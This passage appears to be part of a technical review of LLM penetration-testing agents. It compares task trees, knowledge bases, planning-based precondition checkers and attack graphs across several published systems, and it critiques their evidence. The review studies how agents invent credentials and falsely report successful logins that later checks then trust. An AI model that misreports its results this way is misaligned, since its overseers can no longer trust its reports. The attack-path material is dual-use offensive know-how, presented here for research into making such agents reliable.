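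On those results, the fixed tree completed 61 more subtasks than the other design with Llama-3-8B, 59 more with Gemini-1.5 and three more with GPT-4. The paper also reports averages over the three models, 74.4% for the fixed tree and 35.2% for the other design, but GPT-4 contributed little to that difference. Its three extra subtasks came from two of the medium machines, and the two designs did equally well on the other eight machines. The paper reports one result for each machine and model, with no measure of how much runs vary, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

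The reduction in queries to the model is more convincing. Over the ten machines, GPT-4 needed 1,334 queries with its own tree and 530 with the fixed one, about 60% fewer. The paper's headline figure of 205.9% more queries for GPT-4 with its own tree matches only the four machines that all three models completed with the fixed tree. Over all ten, the figure is about 152%. Some reduction is unsurprising, because PentestGPT has to query the model to revise its tree, while the new design uses program code.

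All three models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations before the strongest models of late 2026. The fixed tree helped the two weaker models a lot and the strongest one hardly at all, so there is little reason to expect a large gain in completed subtasks from a current model. Nakano and colleagues expect freer agents to do better in the long run as models improve at planning. They still see a use for the fixed tree with small models, and in tests where someone needs to limit what the agent does.

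### What the trial shows about checking

Nakano and colleagues present their tree as a remedy for hallucinated steps, but they counted subtasks and queries, not how often either agent proposed a step based on something false or how often the tree prevented one. It is therefore unclear whether the improvement came from fewer hallucinated steps.

In the paper's own example of failure, Gemini-1.5 was working with a tree it had written itself. It received the results of a scan and then told the tester to run the same scan again. In the paper's tests, this kind of repetition was common with self-written trees and never occurred with the fixed one. It is a serious fault in an agent, but it is not a hallucinated step, and a simple record of finished tasks is enough to prevent it.

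In the trial, the fixed tree changed three things at once. It gave the model ATT&CK's names and descriptions, kept a reliable record of what the agent had done and found, and narrowed the choice of the next task, which is the part that resembles a check. Nakano and colleagues give an example where narrowing the choice seems to have mattered. When a scan revealed a remote-login service, the agent with its own tree often spent too long trying to get in that way, while the agent with the fixed tree moved on to more promising services. A checker that only rejected false steps would not have produced this improvement in planning.

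Separating the three would have required testing more versions of the agent, such as one that wrote its own tree but had program code store it. Without those tests, memory is at least as good an explanation as checking. Peng and colleagues read the logs of many agent systems and concluded that poor memory management was the main reason many of them failed. They also found that agents that kept their findings in a tree or graph usually had an advantage in long attacks.

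The choice of baseline also matters. In Peng and colleagues' comparison of 15 systems, a modified version of PentestGPT came last, with 18 points out of 130. The two commercial coding agents, which had no special tree, scored 72 and 69. The challenges and language model differed from Nakano and colleagues', so the scores can't be used to judge their baseline precisely, but they suggest that outperforming PentestGPT is no longer a demanding test.

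The fixed tree checks only the choice of technique. It rules out invented techniques and those the designers did not allow at that point. The model still writes its own commands within a task, so it can name a tool that does not exist or aim at the wrong machine. The target's error messages, not the catalogue, expose many of these mistakes.

A false success can pass through the tree undetected. Suppose the agent tries to log in to F and fails, but the model classifies the failure as a success. It recommends marking the task as complete, and the code then lists the tasks that follow a successful login. Every later choice will be on the permitted list, even though the agent does not control F. The human tester might notice the mistake and correct the status, but the paper does not report how often that happened, so we can't tell how much of the checking a person did.

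The two hard machines show the other limit. With the fixed tree, each of the three models completed 4 of 8 subtasks on one and 3 of 13 on the other, and GPT-4 completed the same numbers with its own tree. To progress on the first machine, the agent had to recognise a known flaw in the Windows login system and understand the conditions in which it applies. The tree could list gaining higher privileges as a permissible next task, but it held no information about those conditions.

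### The same knowledge as advice

The fixed tree suggests that general knowledge about attacks can help an agent. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six agent systems, suggests that it can also get in the way. In the full results, four of the six scored higher afterwards:

| System | With knowledge base | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
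| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |

Most of these changes are small. Each system attempted each challenge twice, and a success earned two, three or five points, depending on difficulty. LuaN1aoAgent's gain of seven points amounts to one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard one. With the knowledge base available, its agents completed a lookup in only half of the 44 logs, and lookups never made up more than 1.8% of the tool calls in a log. Material they read so rarely is unlikely to have held them back much, and chance may account for the whole change.

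Cruiser is a better case because the logs contain an explanation. Its knowledge base included examples of common passwords, and the agent stuck to them when it tried to log in, so it failed at the first stage of several challenges. Without the examples, it found the right username and password through its own tests. People do use passwords like those in the examples, but these targets had different ones.

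Other systems went wrong in similar ways. On one challenge, two systems retrieved material about forged login tokens and pursued that idea for a while, although the weakness was in a web form. Both eventually dropped it, and CTFSOLVER went on to solve the challenge. On another, the retrieved material covered the right type of weakness but not the target's unusual variant. When the standard methods failed, the agent wrongly decided that the weakness was of another type.

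These results do not contradict Nakano and colleagues'. Four of the six knowledge bases consisted mainly of detailed methods for particular weaknesses, whereas the fixed tree used broad descriptions of techniques. The agents also had to decide when to consult a knowledge base, and mostly didn't, while the fixed tree was used at every choice of task. Peng and colleagues also tested a much stronger model than Llama-3-8B, and that model had less need to be told what a penetration test involves.

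Some of the misleading material might have done less harm in a checker, because a checker consults an entry only after the agent has proposed a step. Advice affects which steps the agent thinks of, so a true but irrelevant entry, such as the one about forged tokens, makes an unpromising line of attack look promising and draws effort away from better ones. If the agent proposes to a checker that it test the web form, the entry about forged tokens doesn't affect the verdict, and the test goes ahead.

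This advantage depends on how the checker treats gaps. If it contained Cruiser's list of passwords and followed the closed-world assumption, it would reject the correct password, which is not on the list. The agent would then be worse off than if it had the list only as advice, which it could ignore. The checker would also reject the unusual variant of the weakness. A checker that returned "unknown" in such cases would let both steps through, but it would also let through many steps that it should reject.

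Peng and colleagues compared systems with and without their knowledge bases, but did not compare using the same material as advice with using it as a check. The closest example in their experiment is CTFSOLVER, which runs ready-made tests from its knowledge base against every page it finds, without a request from its agent. The target's response shows whether a weakness is present. These tests reliably helped on the challenge built around a publicly known flaw, which CTFSOLVER failed both times without the knowledge base.

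## Checking whether a step's preconditions hold

To reject the direct login from W to D, a checker needs a record of the target's current state and a description of what each action requires and changes. Automated planning, a branch of AI, has a standard notation for both.

### States, actions and plans

In classical planning, the simplest form of automated planning, a state is a set of facts. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact outside the set counts as false. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions, *pre(a)*, and two sets of effects: the facts it makes true, *add(a)*, and the facts it makes false, *del(a)*. The action is applicable in a state *S* when every precondition is in the set:

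*pre(a) ⊆ S*

Carrying it out removes the deleted facts and adds the new ones:

*S′ = (S \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)*

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the usual definitions. A plan, which is a sequence of actions, is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produce. It is valid if it also ends in a state where the goal holds. Finding a valid plan can require searching an enormous number of states, but checking one is easy because a program only has to go through it once, comparing each action's preconditions with the current state and then updating the state.

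Planning researchers usually write their descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, PDDL succeeded a formalism called STRIPS, and a program called VAL can check PDDL plans. Each description has a domain, which defines the types of object and the actions, and a problem, which lists the particular objects, the initial facts and the goal. In a security test, the domain would hold general knowledge about attacks, and the problem would hold facts about one network.

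### The direct login and the route through F

At the start of the three-machine example, the state contains five facts:

- *controls(W)*: the agent controls W.
- *reaches(W, F)* and *reaches(F, D)*: these are the only two connections.
- *holds(F)*: the agent holds a credential for F.
- *stored(D, F)*: the credential for D is on F.

The example's two rules become two actions, neither of which deletes anything:

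| Action | Preconditions | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| *login(x, y)*: log in to *y* from *x* | *controls(x)*, *reaches(x, y)*, *holds(y)* | *controls(y)* |
| *read(y, x)*: read the credential for *y* on *x* | *controls(x)*, *stored(y, x)* | *holds(y)* |

The checker looks up three preconditions for the direct login, *login(W, D)*. It finds *controls(W)* but not *reaches(W, D)* or *holds(D)*, so it rejects the step. It can also report the two missing facts to the agent, which is more useful than a rejection alone.

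The route through F passes at every step:

| Step | Preconditions, all in the state | Fact added |
|---|---|---|
| *login(W, F)* | *controls(W)*, *reaches(W, F)*, *holds(F)* | *controls(F)* |
| *read(D, F)* | *controls(F)*, *stored(D, F)* | *holds(D)* |
| *login(F, D)* | *controls(F)*, *reaches(F, D)*, *holds(D)* | *controls(D)* |

The order of the steps matters because the agent cannot read the credential on F until the first login has added *controls(F)*. The source of the login matters too. After the second step the agent holds the credential for D, but *login(W, D)* still fails because *reaches(W, D)* is missing. MulVAL's simplified movement rule allowed logins like this.

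A planning model can also represent an attacker losing access, which MulVAL assumes never happens. If the agent could restart F, the description of that action could delete *controls(F)*. After a restart, the checker would reject *login(F, D)* until the agent logged in to F again.

### What a passed plan guarantees

A plan that passes this check is valid if the recorded facts are true and the action descriptions are correct. If the record is true before an action and the description lists everything the action needs, the action will work. If the description also lists everything the action changes, the updated record is true too, and the same reasoning applies to the next action. A plan that passes ends with the goal in the record, so the plan achieves the goal.

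This check does not show whether the plan is efficient or authorised by the owner. It also assumes that only the agent's actions change the network. If an administrator changes D's password after the agent has read the old one, the last login fails even though the plan passed.

Suppose the record wrongly contains *reaches(W, D)*, perhaps because the agent misread a scan and its software stored the mistake. Once the agent has the credential for D, the checker approves a login from W, but the login fails. In this example, a true fact missing from the record would make the checker block a sound step.

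Wrong action descriptions cause more varied errors. If D also requires a one-time code and the description of a login omits it, the checker passes a login that cannot work. If the description includes administrator rights that a login does not need, the checker blocks the only route to D. An overstated effect is harder to trace because the failure appears in a later step than the one whose description is wrong. For example, if the agent's account on F is not allowed to open the file that holds the credential for D, the login to F still succeeds and the software adds *controls(F)* because the description lists it as an effect. The checker then passes a read that fails.

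Language models do not yet write such descriptions reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that the PDDL they write is mostly correct in form, but that only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. As with the ontology rules, checking only the form would miss most of these errors.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) takes precautions against wrong tool descriptions when checking the plans of agents that do jobs such as cancelling airline bookings. A language model drafts the descriptions, and people inspect and correct them. During a run, software compares each result with the described effect and aborts the run if they differ, because the plan was verified using a description that has turned out to be wrong. A security agent could not adopt that rule unchanged, because attacks often fail for reasons that nobody could have known beforehand, and aborting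 after every unexpected result would end most tests early.

### The argument for proposing and testing

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues used this kind of guarantee to argue that language models should propose plans and outside checkers should test them.

Kambhampati and colleagues drew their evidence against letting models plan alone from puzzles with formal rules. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Results got worse when the researchers gave actions and objects misleading or meaningless names. Renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, so they concluded that the models were probably recalling similar plans rather than working one out.

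Kambhampati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to colour graphs so that no two connected points matched. It was no better at verifying solutions than at producing them, although checking is usually easier than solving. Having it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

They still saw a use for the models' broad knowledge. In their design, a model proposes a plan and a set of checkers tests it. If a checker rejects the plan, it returns a simple failure notice, one error, or all the errors, and the model tries again. Human experts help write and approve the action descriptions once for each domain but take no part in the loop. With VAL as the checker, success reached 82% within 15 rounds in Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and 70% in a puzzle about delivering packages. It was only about 10%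 in a version of Blocks World with altered names, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a solution.

The last result shows that a checker can stop invalid plans from getting through but cannot ensure that the language model ever proposes a valid one. If an agent never proposes going through F, a checker can reject its direct logins to D indefinitely without bringing it closer to a valid plan. Kambhampati and colleagues allow for checkers that suggest repairs, which would help here, but such a checker does some of the planning itself. They also limit the guarantee, describing a plan that passes VAL as "guaranteed correct by its model", meaning VAL's model of the puzzle.

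Two follow-up papers kept the same position. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) tested the design more fully and reported notable improvements with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) examined OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It found o1 much better at producing plans than earlier models, but "still fallible and without guarantees".

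### What has been answered since

The claim that language models cannot plan is now hard to defend. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models and classical planners 360 new problems from eight domains of an international planning competition. Some problems involved restacking as many as 477 blocks. The models worked without tools, and each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

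| Planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against the 2024 argument, which relied heavily on models failing when the names changed. The model recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so memory may have helped there, but in the other four it solved only seven fewer problems than before.

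There is now also evidence that models can check their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its plan action by action, test each precondition and write out the resulting state. A classical checker follows the same procedure, but the model does it in text. On Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, success rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five such checks. With a true validator in place of the model's own judgement, success was 91.5%.

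Most of that improvement comes from going through the preconditions. In a separate test with up to seven blocks and no voting, self-checking raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. When the researchers removed parts of the instructions in stages, success fell to 74.4% without the action definitions, 64.0% without the numbered procedure as well, and 57.5% once the instruction to verify each action was also gone, barely above the result with no check. The most common remaining error was false acceptance, which is the worse kind for a check on hallucinated steps because it lets bad steps through.

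*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) goes further and argues that better prompting alone can outperform systems with outside verifiers. That may well be right about success rates, but users can't tell from a high success rate which plans are wrong. Corrêa and colleagues themselves ran every plan through VAL and counted only those that passed.

These experiments also leave out the hardest part of a black-box penetration test, which is finding the facts about the target. They give the model a complete and true list of facts and test only whether it reasons correctly from them. As models improve, a checker that only repeats the reasoning from the agent's own facts will catch fewer errors, but one with independent facts about the target can still catch errors in the agent's facts that better reasoning cannot.

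Results are also worse when models act step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared this with writing out a complete plan on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, over 1,800 runs. The best configuration that wrote out a complete plan solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the best result for agents that carried out actions one at a time was 40%. These agents could look up the task and the current state at any time, so they could have made a full plan first and then followed it, but they mostly acted without looking. Most of the failed runs ended when an agent tried an action whose preconditions did not hold.

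The 40% is partly due to a strict rule that ended the run after a single inapplicable action. In a penetration test, a refused login usually wastes only some time. Some of the models were also old, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Still, these are the failures that a precondition check is meant to prevent. The experiment did not test a checker that blocked the bad action and let the agent continue, so it does not show how many of the runs such a checker could save.

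Models may need more help judging whether a goal is reachable than checking single steps. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how open models of up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 planning questions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action is applicable and what it changes, but did little to improve answers about reachability, meaning whether any sequence of actions could bring about a given state. If security agents show the same pattern, an outside planner would be more useful for finding out whether D is reachable than for checking the next login. However, the models were small, and the long plans in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment suggest that the strongest models are less limited in this way.

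*Soteria* offers some evidence that checking a whole plan is better than blocking single steps. The system verifies the plan before the agent acts, and a monitor then checks each action during the run. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the verified plan to decide what to do instead. He and colleagues tested the system on 207 tasks outside security. Its agents never broke the specified rules, while the best rival system complied in at most 93% of cases. This difference is expected because the monitor blocks any action that would break the rules used for scoring. Task completion is more informative, and the agents completed 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points more tasks than the best rival, depending on the model and benchmark.

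### CheckMate

CheckMate brings classical planning into a working penetration-testing agent. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, built it after watching Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lose track of its plans. The work has three parts:

1. A planner compares the recorded facts with the preconditions of a library of ready-made actions and lists the actions that are possible now.
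2. A language model picks one, and an agent carries it out with instructions written for that action.
3. Software turns the output into new facts. Fixed rules handle output with a regular format, and a language model interprets the rest.

Like Nakano and colleagues' fixed tree, this design limits the agent as well as checking it, and it can record a false success when a language model interprets the output. It also loses part of the guarantee of classical planning, which assumes that the planner knows the whole state and can predict every effect. A tester doesn't know what a scan will show until the scan finishes, so CheckMate leaves the effects of such actions open until the output arrives. It can confirm that the next action's preconditions are on record, but it cannot verify a complete plan that depends on results not yet available.

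Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 containers, small isolated environments that each run software with a known weakness. In 88% of attempts, CheckMate reached an interactive session on the target, meaning that it could run commands there as an ordinary user. The paper reports success rates over 20% higher than those of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing system tested, but does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

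On 20 tasks that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, 53% less money and 54% less time than Claude Code. When Wang and colleagues ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded in all three runs on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75% of them.

In one example, CheckMate broke into an old messaging server in three steps, while Claude Code took 26. Some of Claude Code's trouble counts as a failed precondition, because it started scans without the permissions they needed. It then switched to more complicated methods when it could have obtained the permissions. Most of its other wasted steps came from scanning the same machine several times over different ranges, and from dropping one line of attack for another and later returning to the first. A precondition check would have passed many of these steps because they were possible, even though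 they were poor choices.

The containers also test only some kinds of preconditions. Each simulates a weakness in a single application, so the agent rarely has to work out which machine can reach which. An error like the direct login from W to D would hardly ever come up.

### Precondition checks or ready-made actions?

CheckMate differs from Claude Code in at least three ways: it filters actions by their preconditions, it stores the state of the test outside the language model, and it comes with a library of ready-made actions. The library could explain much of the improvement even without precondition checks, because each action already specifies the right tool and most of the command. Wang and colleagues had noticed that Claude Code tended to write its own scripts when better specialised tools were available.

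Their ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a system to find out which parts matter, does not settle this. It compared four systems on 20 tasks, with three runs of each:

| System | Ready-made actions | State kept outside the model | Precondition filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | No |
| Claude Code with a searchable collection of tool descriptions | No | No | No |
| Claude Code with a structured planning file | No | Yes, but the model updates it | No |
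| CheckMate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest of the four. The results are good evidence for the whole package but weak evidence for the precondition check on its own. No version had the ready-made actions without the precondition filter, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A version that offered the model the complete library at every step, including impossible actions, would have made that comparison possible. Wang and colleagues also did not count how often each system attempted something impossible, which would have been a more direct measure.

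### Incalmo

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer to separating these parts, and it attacks larger targets, simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. A language model plans in terms of five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. One service stores the facts the system gathers about the network. An attack-graph service uses those facts to work out which paths to a given machine are possible, and returns only those paths when the model or one of the programs queries it.

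The attack graph filters the available paths but cannot block a step. With Sonnet 4, Incalmo obtained at least one important asset in 37 of 40 networks, while the best earlier system, using the same model, did so in 3.

Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on ten of the networks with ten language models. When they removed the five high-level tasks but kept both services and 19 smaller ready-made actions, no model succeeded in any network. When they instead removed the two services and kept the high-level tasks, each model succeeded in one to five fewer networks than with the full system.

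The high-level tasks clearly mattered more than the model's access to the attack graph. This is a reason for caution about CheckMate, whose results may also come mostly from its ready-made actions. The attack graph may still have been valuable, because the programs that carried out the tasks kept using it in the second version. That version also denied the model both the attack graph and the stored facts, so some of the loss in performance may be due to poorer memory.

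In many runs the model did not query the service for remaining paths, though it could have, so it left important assets untouched. CheckMate's planner runs at every step without the model having to call it.

The three networks in which Incalmo never succeeded required scans from both outside and inside. The system did not seem to account for how a scan's results can depend on where it starts. Singer and colleagues suggest extending the attack-graph service to reason about network segments and access rules. In the three-machine example, this would mean recording that F can reach D, not just that the attacker can.

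## When the agent writes the model it is checked against

In a black-box test, most of the facts that a precondition check relies on come from the agent's own work. Some systems even have a language model write the whole model of the target, including the state of every task. Separate software may run the check, but if it uses information the agent supplied, the verdict still depends on the judgement of the agent being tested.

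### Three questions about independence

How independent a check is depends on the answers to three questions:

- *Who wrote the vocabulary?* This covers the types of thing the model can contain, the relations between them and the rules for actions.
- *Who recorded the facts?* Someone or something has to enter that W can reach F, or that the agent holds a credential.
- *Who gives the verdict?* This may be a program that follows fixed rules, a person or a language model.

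MulVAL uses no language model. At the other extreme, the original PentestGPT's language model writes the task tree, updates the status of each task and decides what to do next.

VulnBot, another system that Peng and colleagues reviewed, uses a task graph whose edges show which tasks depend on others. Its developers fixed three phases (reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation), and a language model fills in the tasks and revises them as results arrive. Such a graph can stop an agent from starting a task before the tasks it depends on are done. But the model also judges whether those earlier tasks succeeded, so if it wrongly judges one successful, the agent can still move on, as it can with the fixed tree of ATT&CK techniques.

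Other designs mix the two approaches. *PTFusion*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues, describes a web-testing agent whose developers fixed the types in its graph, such as machines, services and login details. A language model reads tool output and fills in the entries. In *Thinking in Graphs*, dos Santos (2026) presents ChainGraph, in which the agent fills in a graph database and links each claim to a saved copy of the raw output behind it. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) took facts from scanners and had a language model draft new MulVAL rules, which people then inspected. *Cybersecurity AI*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), describes G-CTR, which uses a language model to draw an attack graph from the agent's log.

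| System | Vocabulary and rules | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MulVAL | Developers | Scanners and administrators | Logic engine |
| Stevanovic and Wachter's pipeline | Language model, with human inspection | Scanners | Logic engine |
| CheckMate | Developers | Fixed rules and a language model | Classical planner |
| Nakano and colleagues' fixed tree | Researchers, using ATT&CK | Language model and a human tester | Program code lists the permitted tasks |
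| ChainGraph | Developer | The agent, while software saves the raw output | Database queries |
| PTFusion | Developers | Language model | Language model |
| G-CTR | Developers set the format, a language model chooses the contents | Language model, from the agent's log | A calculation ranks paths but passes or fails nothing |
| VulnBot | Developers set the phases, a language model writes the tasks | Language model | Language model |
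| PentestGPT | Language model | Language model | Language model |

The column for facts matters most for catching hallucinated steps, because a good vocabulary and a reliable engine cannot make up for a false entry. Dos Santos argues that with a graph database, finding a chain of attacks becomes a query that returns the same path every time, but the query would return that path just as reliably if the agent had invented one of the links.

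### Consistency and truth

Suppose the agent in the three-machine example has logged in to F but has not read the credential for D. It records *holds(D)* anyway, perhaps because a summary turned its plan to read the credential into a result. It then proposes to log in to D from F:

| Precondition | On record | True |
|---|---|---|
| *controls(F)* | Yes | Yes |
| *reaches(F, D)* | Yes | Yes |
| *holds(D)* | Yes | No |

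The checker passes the step, but the login fails. Every later check that relies on *holds(D)* will also find it in the record. If the agent also mistakes the failed login for a success, the record will contain *controls(D)*, and the checker will confirm that the agent has reached its goal.

Let *R* be the set of recorded facts and *S* the set of true ones. The checker tests whether *pre(a) ⊆ R*, but the action needs *pre(a) ⊆ S*. When the agent writes *R* and the checker has no other source, nothing in the procedure compares *R* with *S*.

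The check can still show that the agent's statements are inconsistent. It would block a login to D from W, because the agent has never recorded a connection between them. A stricter version might accept *holds(D)* only as the effect of a recorded read, and would reject it here because no read was recorded. Both results are useful, but neither identifies which statement is wrong. If the agent had also invented the read, its account would be consistent but false.

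Checking the agent's claims against raw tool output can avoid this problem, because the agent did not write that output. In ChainGraph, software saves each tool's output with a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. In the example, *holds(D)* would either have no link to saved output or link to output that contains no credential.

The hash shows only that nobody has changed the output. Someone still has to read the output and decide whether it supports the claim. ChainGraph keeps unproven findings out of its path calculations, but the agent itself estimates the confidence figure for each finding. Dos Santos leaves how reliably a model fills in the graph outside the paper's scope. Raw output can also be false when the target supplies misleading information.

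### How G-CTR builds and ranks its graph

G-CTR uses its graph to advise the agent, in a cycle that repeats about every 80 tool calls:

1. A language model reads the agent's log and picks out the important elements, such as addresses, databases and weaknesses. It links them into a graph of at most 25 nodes and marks the vulnerable ones.
2. Software tidies the graph. It ignores loops, removes dead ends that contain no weakness and connects any stray starting points to a single start.
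3. Software scores the steps and solves a game between an attacker and a defender, which gives each path a probability.
4. Either fixed rules or a language model turn the result into a short digest, which the software adds to the agent's standing instructions.

In the game, the attacker moves along a path towards a target while the defender inspects one place at a time. If *σ(c)* is the probability that the defender inspects place *c*, and *P(c)* the probability that the attacker is there, the defender's chance of catching the attacker is

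*U = Σ σ(c) P(c)*

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The attacker's strategy determines the ranking of paths.

The calculation takes the graph as given. Its effort scores come from the log, as a weighted average of the messages, text and cost between one node and the next vulnerable one. The part for messages is

*1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)*

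where *m* is the number of messages the step took and *J* the number in the whole log. A step that took one message scores 1, which the paper's comparison table treats as the least effort (a sentence elsewhere in the paper has the scale the other way round). An invented finding may take only one message, so this part of the score would make it look easy to reach.

The tidying can also hide an inconsistency. A credential that the agent never found might appear in the graph with nothing leading to it. Connecting that credential to the start removes this clue that something is wrong.

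### What the match with experts measures

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the graphs on five logs from real bug-hunting exercises. Language models found 70–90% of the key nodes that human experts had marked, and took about a minute at most, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the experts. The graphs were small: the paper reports a range of 6 to 15 nodes, though the graphs it lists have between 4 and 14. In the first exercise, each of the six graphs (five by models and one by people) yielded a single path, so there were no alternatives to rank.

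The experts and the models worked from the same messages, so their agreement shows how faithfully the models read the logs, not whether the logs are accurate. If an agent had written that it held a credential it never found, an expert summarising the log might have included the credential too. The researchers also chose only logs with confirmed weaknesses, so the test included no agent that claimed success without finding a real weakness.

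The percentage is the share of the experts' nodes that the models found, so invented nodes would not lower it. It also does not cover the links between nodes, which represent the logic of an attack. In the most complex exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 marked four nodes as vulnerable where the experts had marked two, and at least one of the four was part of the agent's report, not a weakness. The paper also mentions hallucinated nodes, to which GPT-4o was more prone than the other models.

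### Did the graph suppress hallucinations?

The main trial had 44 runs on one practice challenge built around a flaw published in 2014. A run succeeded if the agent extracted the planted token within 40 minutes.

| Guidance | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Digest written by fixed rules | 15 | 3 | 20.0% |
| Digest written by a language model | 14 | 6 | 42.9% |

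The paper's abstract reports that adding the digest raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but those figures compare two ways of writing the digest, and both groups had a graph. With no graph, 2 of 15 runs succeeded, compared with 6 of 14 in the 42.9% group. That difference is larger but still rests on very few successes. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time, compared with about 25% for the difference between the two digests.

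The trial also does not show what caused the improvement. When fixed rules wrote the digest, the agent had only one more success than with no guidance. Most of the improvement appeared when alias1, the language model that also ran the agent, interpreted the results and added tactical advice. A fourth group, in which alias1 read the log and gave advice without any graph or game, would have helped explain this. If that group had done equally well, the benefit would have come from pausing to review the log.

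Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless claim that the guidance "suppresses hallucinations". They did not count invented steps, false facts or false reports of success in any of the three groups. They infer the effect from higher success, lower cost and more consistent use of tools, all of which could have other causes. For example, an agent that explored fewer dead ends would cost less even if it misread output as often as before.

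The paper's claim of a 5.2-fold reduction in variance is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares two digests. With the one written by fixed rules, the number of tool calls ranged from 512 to 3,186, and with the other, from 860 to 1,034. Compared with no guidance, the reduction was only 1.3-fold, which implies that the agent was less consistent with the rule-written digest than with none. Both digests came from the same kind of graph, so the graph alone can hardly explain the steadier behaviour. Consistent behaviour is also not evidence of true beliefs, since an agent could make the same false assumption in every run.

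Seven of the nine authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops both the agent and alias1. The successes are probably real, since a planted token is an objective measure. The company's interest is more of a reason to be careful about the choice of headline comparison and the explanation of the result.

### Focus without new facts

A graph like this could plausibly help the agent even though it contains nothing the agent has not already seen. An agent may miss one important line among hundreds of messages, and a short list of promising routes can draw its attention back to that line. The longest of the five logs had 358 messages, and the agent processed nearly nine million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) to produce it, but an expert summarised it in 14 nodes.

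In the three-machine example, the agent might have learned that only F can reach D, then lost track of this after a long series of scans. A digest that put the route from W through F to D at the top would add no facts, but it could prevent a futile attempt to log in to D from W. It might even keep the agent from making some things up, as recording the real results did for the agents in *AttackPilot*. So the claim about hallucinations is plausible, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could test it by having people label the errors in their existing logs.

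Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on the Attack Path*, built another agent, Intentest, which stores facts and planned steps in a shared graph and has a module that suggests the next step. With the module on, the agent solved the same set of tasks but needed about 33% fewer rounds on the medium tasks it solved and 48% fewer on the hard ones. Better focus would explain this result too, but the module also supplies tactical knowledge, which may be part of the explanation.

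Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran two contests in which teams attacked and defended at the same time. Teams that gave the digest only to their attacker lost more matches than they won against teams with no guidance. They lost 42.9% and won 33.3% in one contest, and lost 23.8% and won 19% in the other, with the rest drawn. The researchers suspect that the attackers fixated on routes that had stopped working, because an agent gives its standing instructions a lot of weight. Teams that gave the digest only to their defender won more matches than they lost in both contests.

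### How false facts pollute a graph

Peng and colleagues, citing PTFusion, warn that hallucinations can pollute the data in an agent's graph and make later planning less reliable. The PTFusion paper reports an error that could cause such pollution, but it does not describe the pollution itself.

When Wang, Gu and colleagues ran PTFusion with GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than their usual one, the agent sometimes invented account names and passwords for an administrator's page, reported that the login had worked, and then could not carry out the next task. This closely resembles the invented credential for D. The paper does not show whether the false login reached the graph, but the graph has a field for whether the agent has found credentials, and a planner that consulted a false entry there would base later steps on it.

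PTFusion's instructions tell the language model not to fabricate anything and to report only what appears in the tool's output. According to the paper, this "fundamentally prevents speculative inaccuracies". But the model might break this rule, and the paper describes no separate program that compares the entries with the output. The invented logins show that such an instruction isn't enough.

A graph, like a summary of the agent's record, usually keeps a claim and drops the output that might have contradicted it. Intentest also makes its facts immutable, on the grounds that the system has verified them. This prevents true facts from being forgotten or overwritten, but it would also protect a false one that got past verification.

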